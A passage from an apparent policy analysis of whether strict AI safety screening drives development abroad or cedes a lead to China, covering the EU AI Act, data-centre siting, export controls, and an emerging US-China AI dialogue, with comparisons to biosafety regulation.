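The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so a developer cannot avoid it by training its model in Texas. The developer would have to give up its European customers, which is a much bigger sacrifice than moving a computing cluster.

In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU, and Apple delayed several AI features there. Meta's main complaint was about data protection and Apple's was about competition law, so neither case shows that safety screening kept a product out of the EU. Both companies also kept developing the products in the United States, so their decisions limited what Europeans could use without moving any dangerous research.

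If a company withholds a hazardous model from Europe, the model isn't reviewed there but can still do harm there, because someone elsewhere could use it to attack a European hospital's computers. The risk is about the same as without the rule, so k is about 1. The rule still does some good as long as other developers stay.

Rules that depend on where a company trains its models would be easier to avoid, but not quickly. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, first among operating AI data centres, at about 946 megawatts. A company cannot move a site like that abroad when a law changes, and the engineers who know how to use it are scarce. It can build its next site elsewhere, though. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, but money and electricity are enough to explain that choice, so it is weak evidence about the effect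 of regulation. Only the largest training runs need sites that are this hard to move, and as algorithms improve, developers will be able to train equally capable models on smaller clusters that many more countries could host.

American export controls make it harder to move a very large AI training run to China. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times, and Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 forecast. But the controls may encourage Chinese companies to design their own chips and to train models with less computation, much as American limits on stem cell research encouraged other countries to invest in it.

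### Does restraint give China the lead?

According to the argument about China, if American developers slow down, Chinese developers will catch up or overtake them, and the most powerful models will then come from companies that American regulators cannot inspect. This argument concerns a race and does not require anyone to move, but its effect on the calculation resembles that of leakage, because the work that a screen delays in one country goes ahead in another.

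The strength of the objection that strict screening moves dangerous research abroad depends on how long the screening delays developers, and reporting duties cause almost no delay. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier, and by September 2026 Chinese companies were making the leading open-weight models. If the gap is still three months, a two-week halt for all American developers would use up about 15% of it, and a three-month review could use up all of it. The loss might be smaller, since developers who train on the outputs of leading models also slow down when the leaders do.

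Companies already act on this reasoning. Semafor and Transformer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Fear of losing a race can therefore weaken voluntary restraint, but this case is not evidence that any pause has helped a rival. Nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI's halts that summer did.

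A Chinese lead would also have to involve less careful developers, or a government more likely to misuse the result, to be more dangerous. Many American officials believe both are true of China, and they may be right, but the value of k here is a political judgement that laboratory records can't settle. China does regulate AI, although its rules have mostly concerned content and services for the public.

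### Making other places safer

A country can lower k as well as L. If foreign laboratories went from three times as risky as those at home to 1.5 times, a review that halves risk would be worthwhile with leakage of up to 50%, rather than 20%. According to MedicalBrief, the 2023 report from King's College London urged the World Health Organization to strengthen its guidance and urged governments to let outside experts audit their laboratories. Those audits would also provide some of the missing evidence about k.

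Fears and ter Meulen report that some EU countries had bodies with legal powers over this research and others did not. The European academies' working group preferred to work through national authorities and saw no need for a new EU body. It wanted every country to have a clear system for giving advice, with shared standards of good practice. This approach is easier to agree on than a single regulator, but it leaves enforcement uneven. A common standard can also be unfair. Selgelid notes an objection that requiring the highest containment level for certain experiments would rule them out in poorer countries, which might then have little reason to cooperate.

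Rules sometimes spread without a treaty. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a frontier model within about a year. But those are states in one country with similar legal systems. King's College London found only one comprehensive dual-use law among 27 countries, more than a decade after the ferret experiments. Funders can act faster than legislatures, as the British, German and Swiss examples suggest. American institutions take part in about half of the published research that Schuerger and colleagues counted, so conditions on American grants could reach many foreign partners, but only while the funding continues.

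China, the country that matters most to the American debate about AI, has at least agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, but by 7 October neither government appeared to have published any shared threshold or test.

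An incident channel could help both countries respond after a dangerous model gets through, but it would not stop a developer from going ahead where the rules are weaker. To prevent that, the two governments would have to require similar checks at about the same stage, and each would need a way to confirm that the other was carrying them out. Large data centres make part of this verification easier because their electricity use makes them hard to hide, but smaller runs would be much harder to verify.
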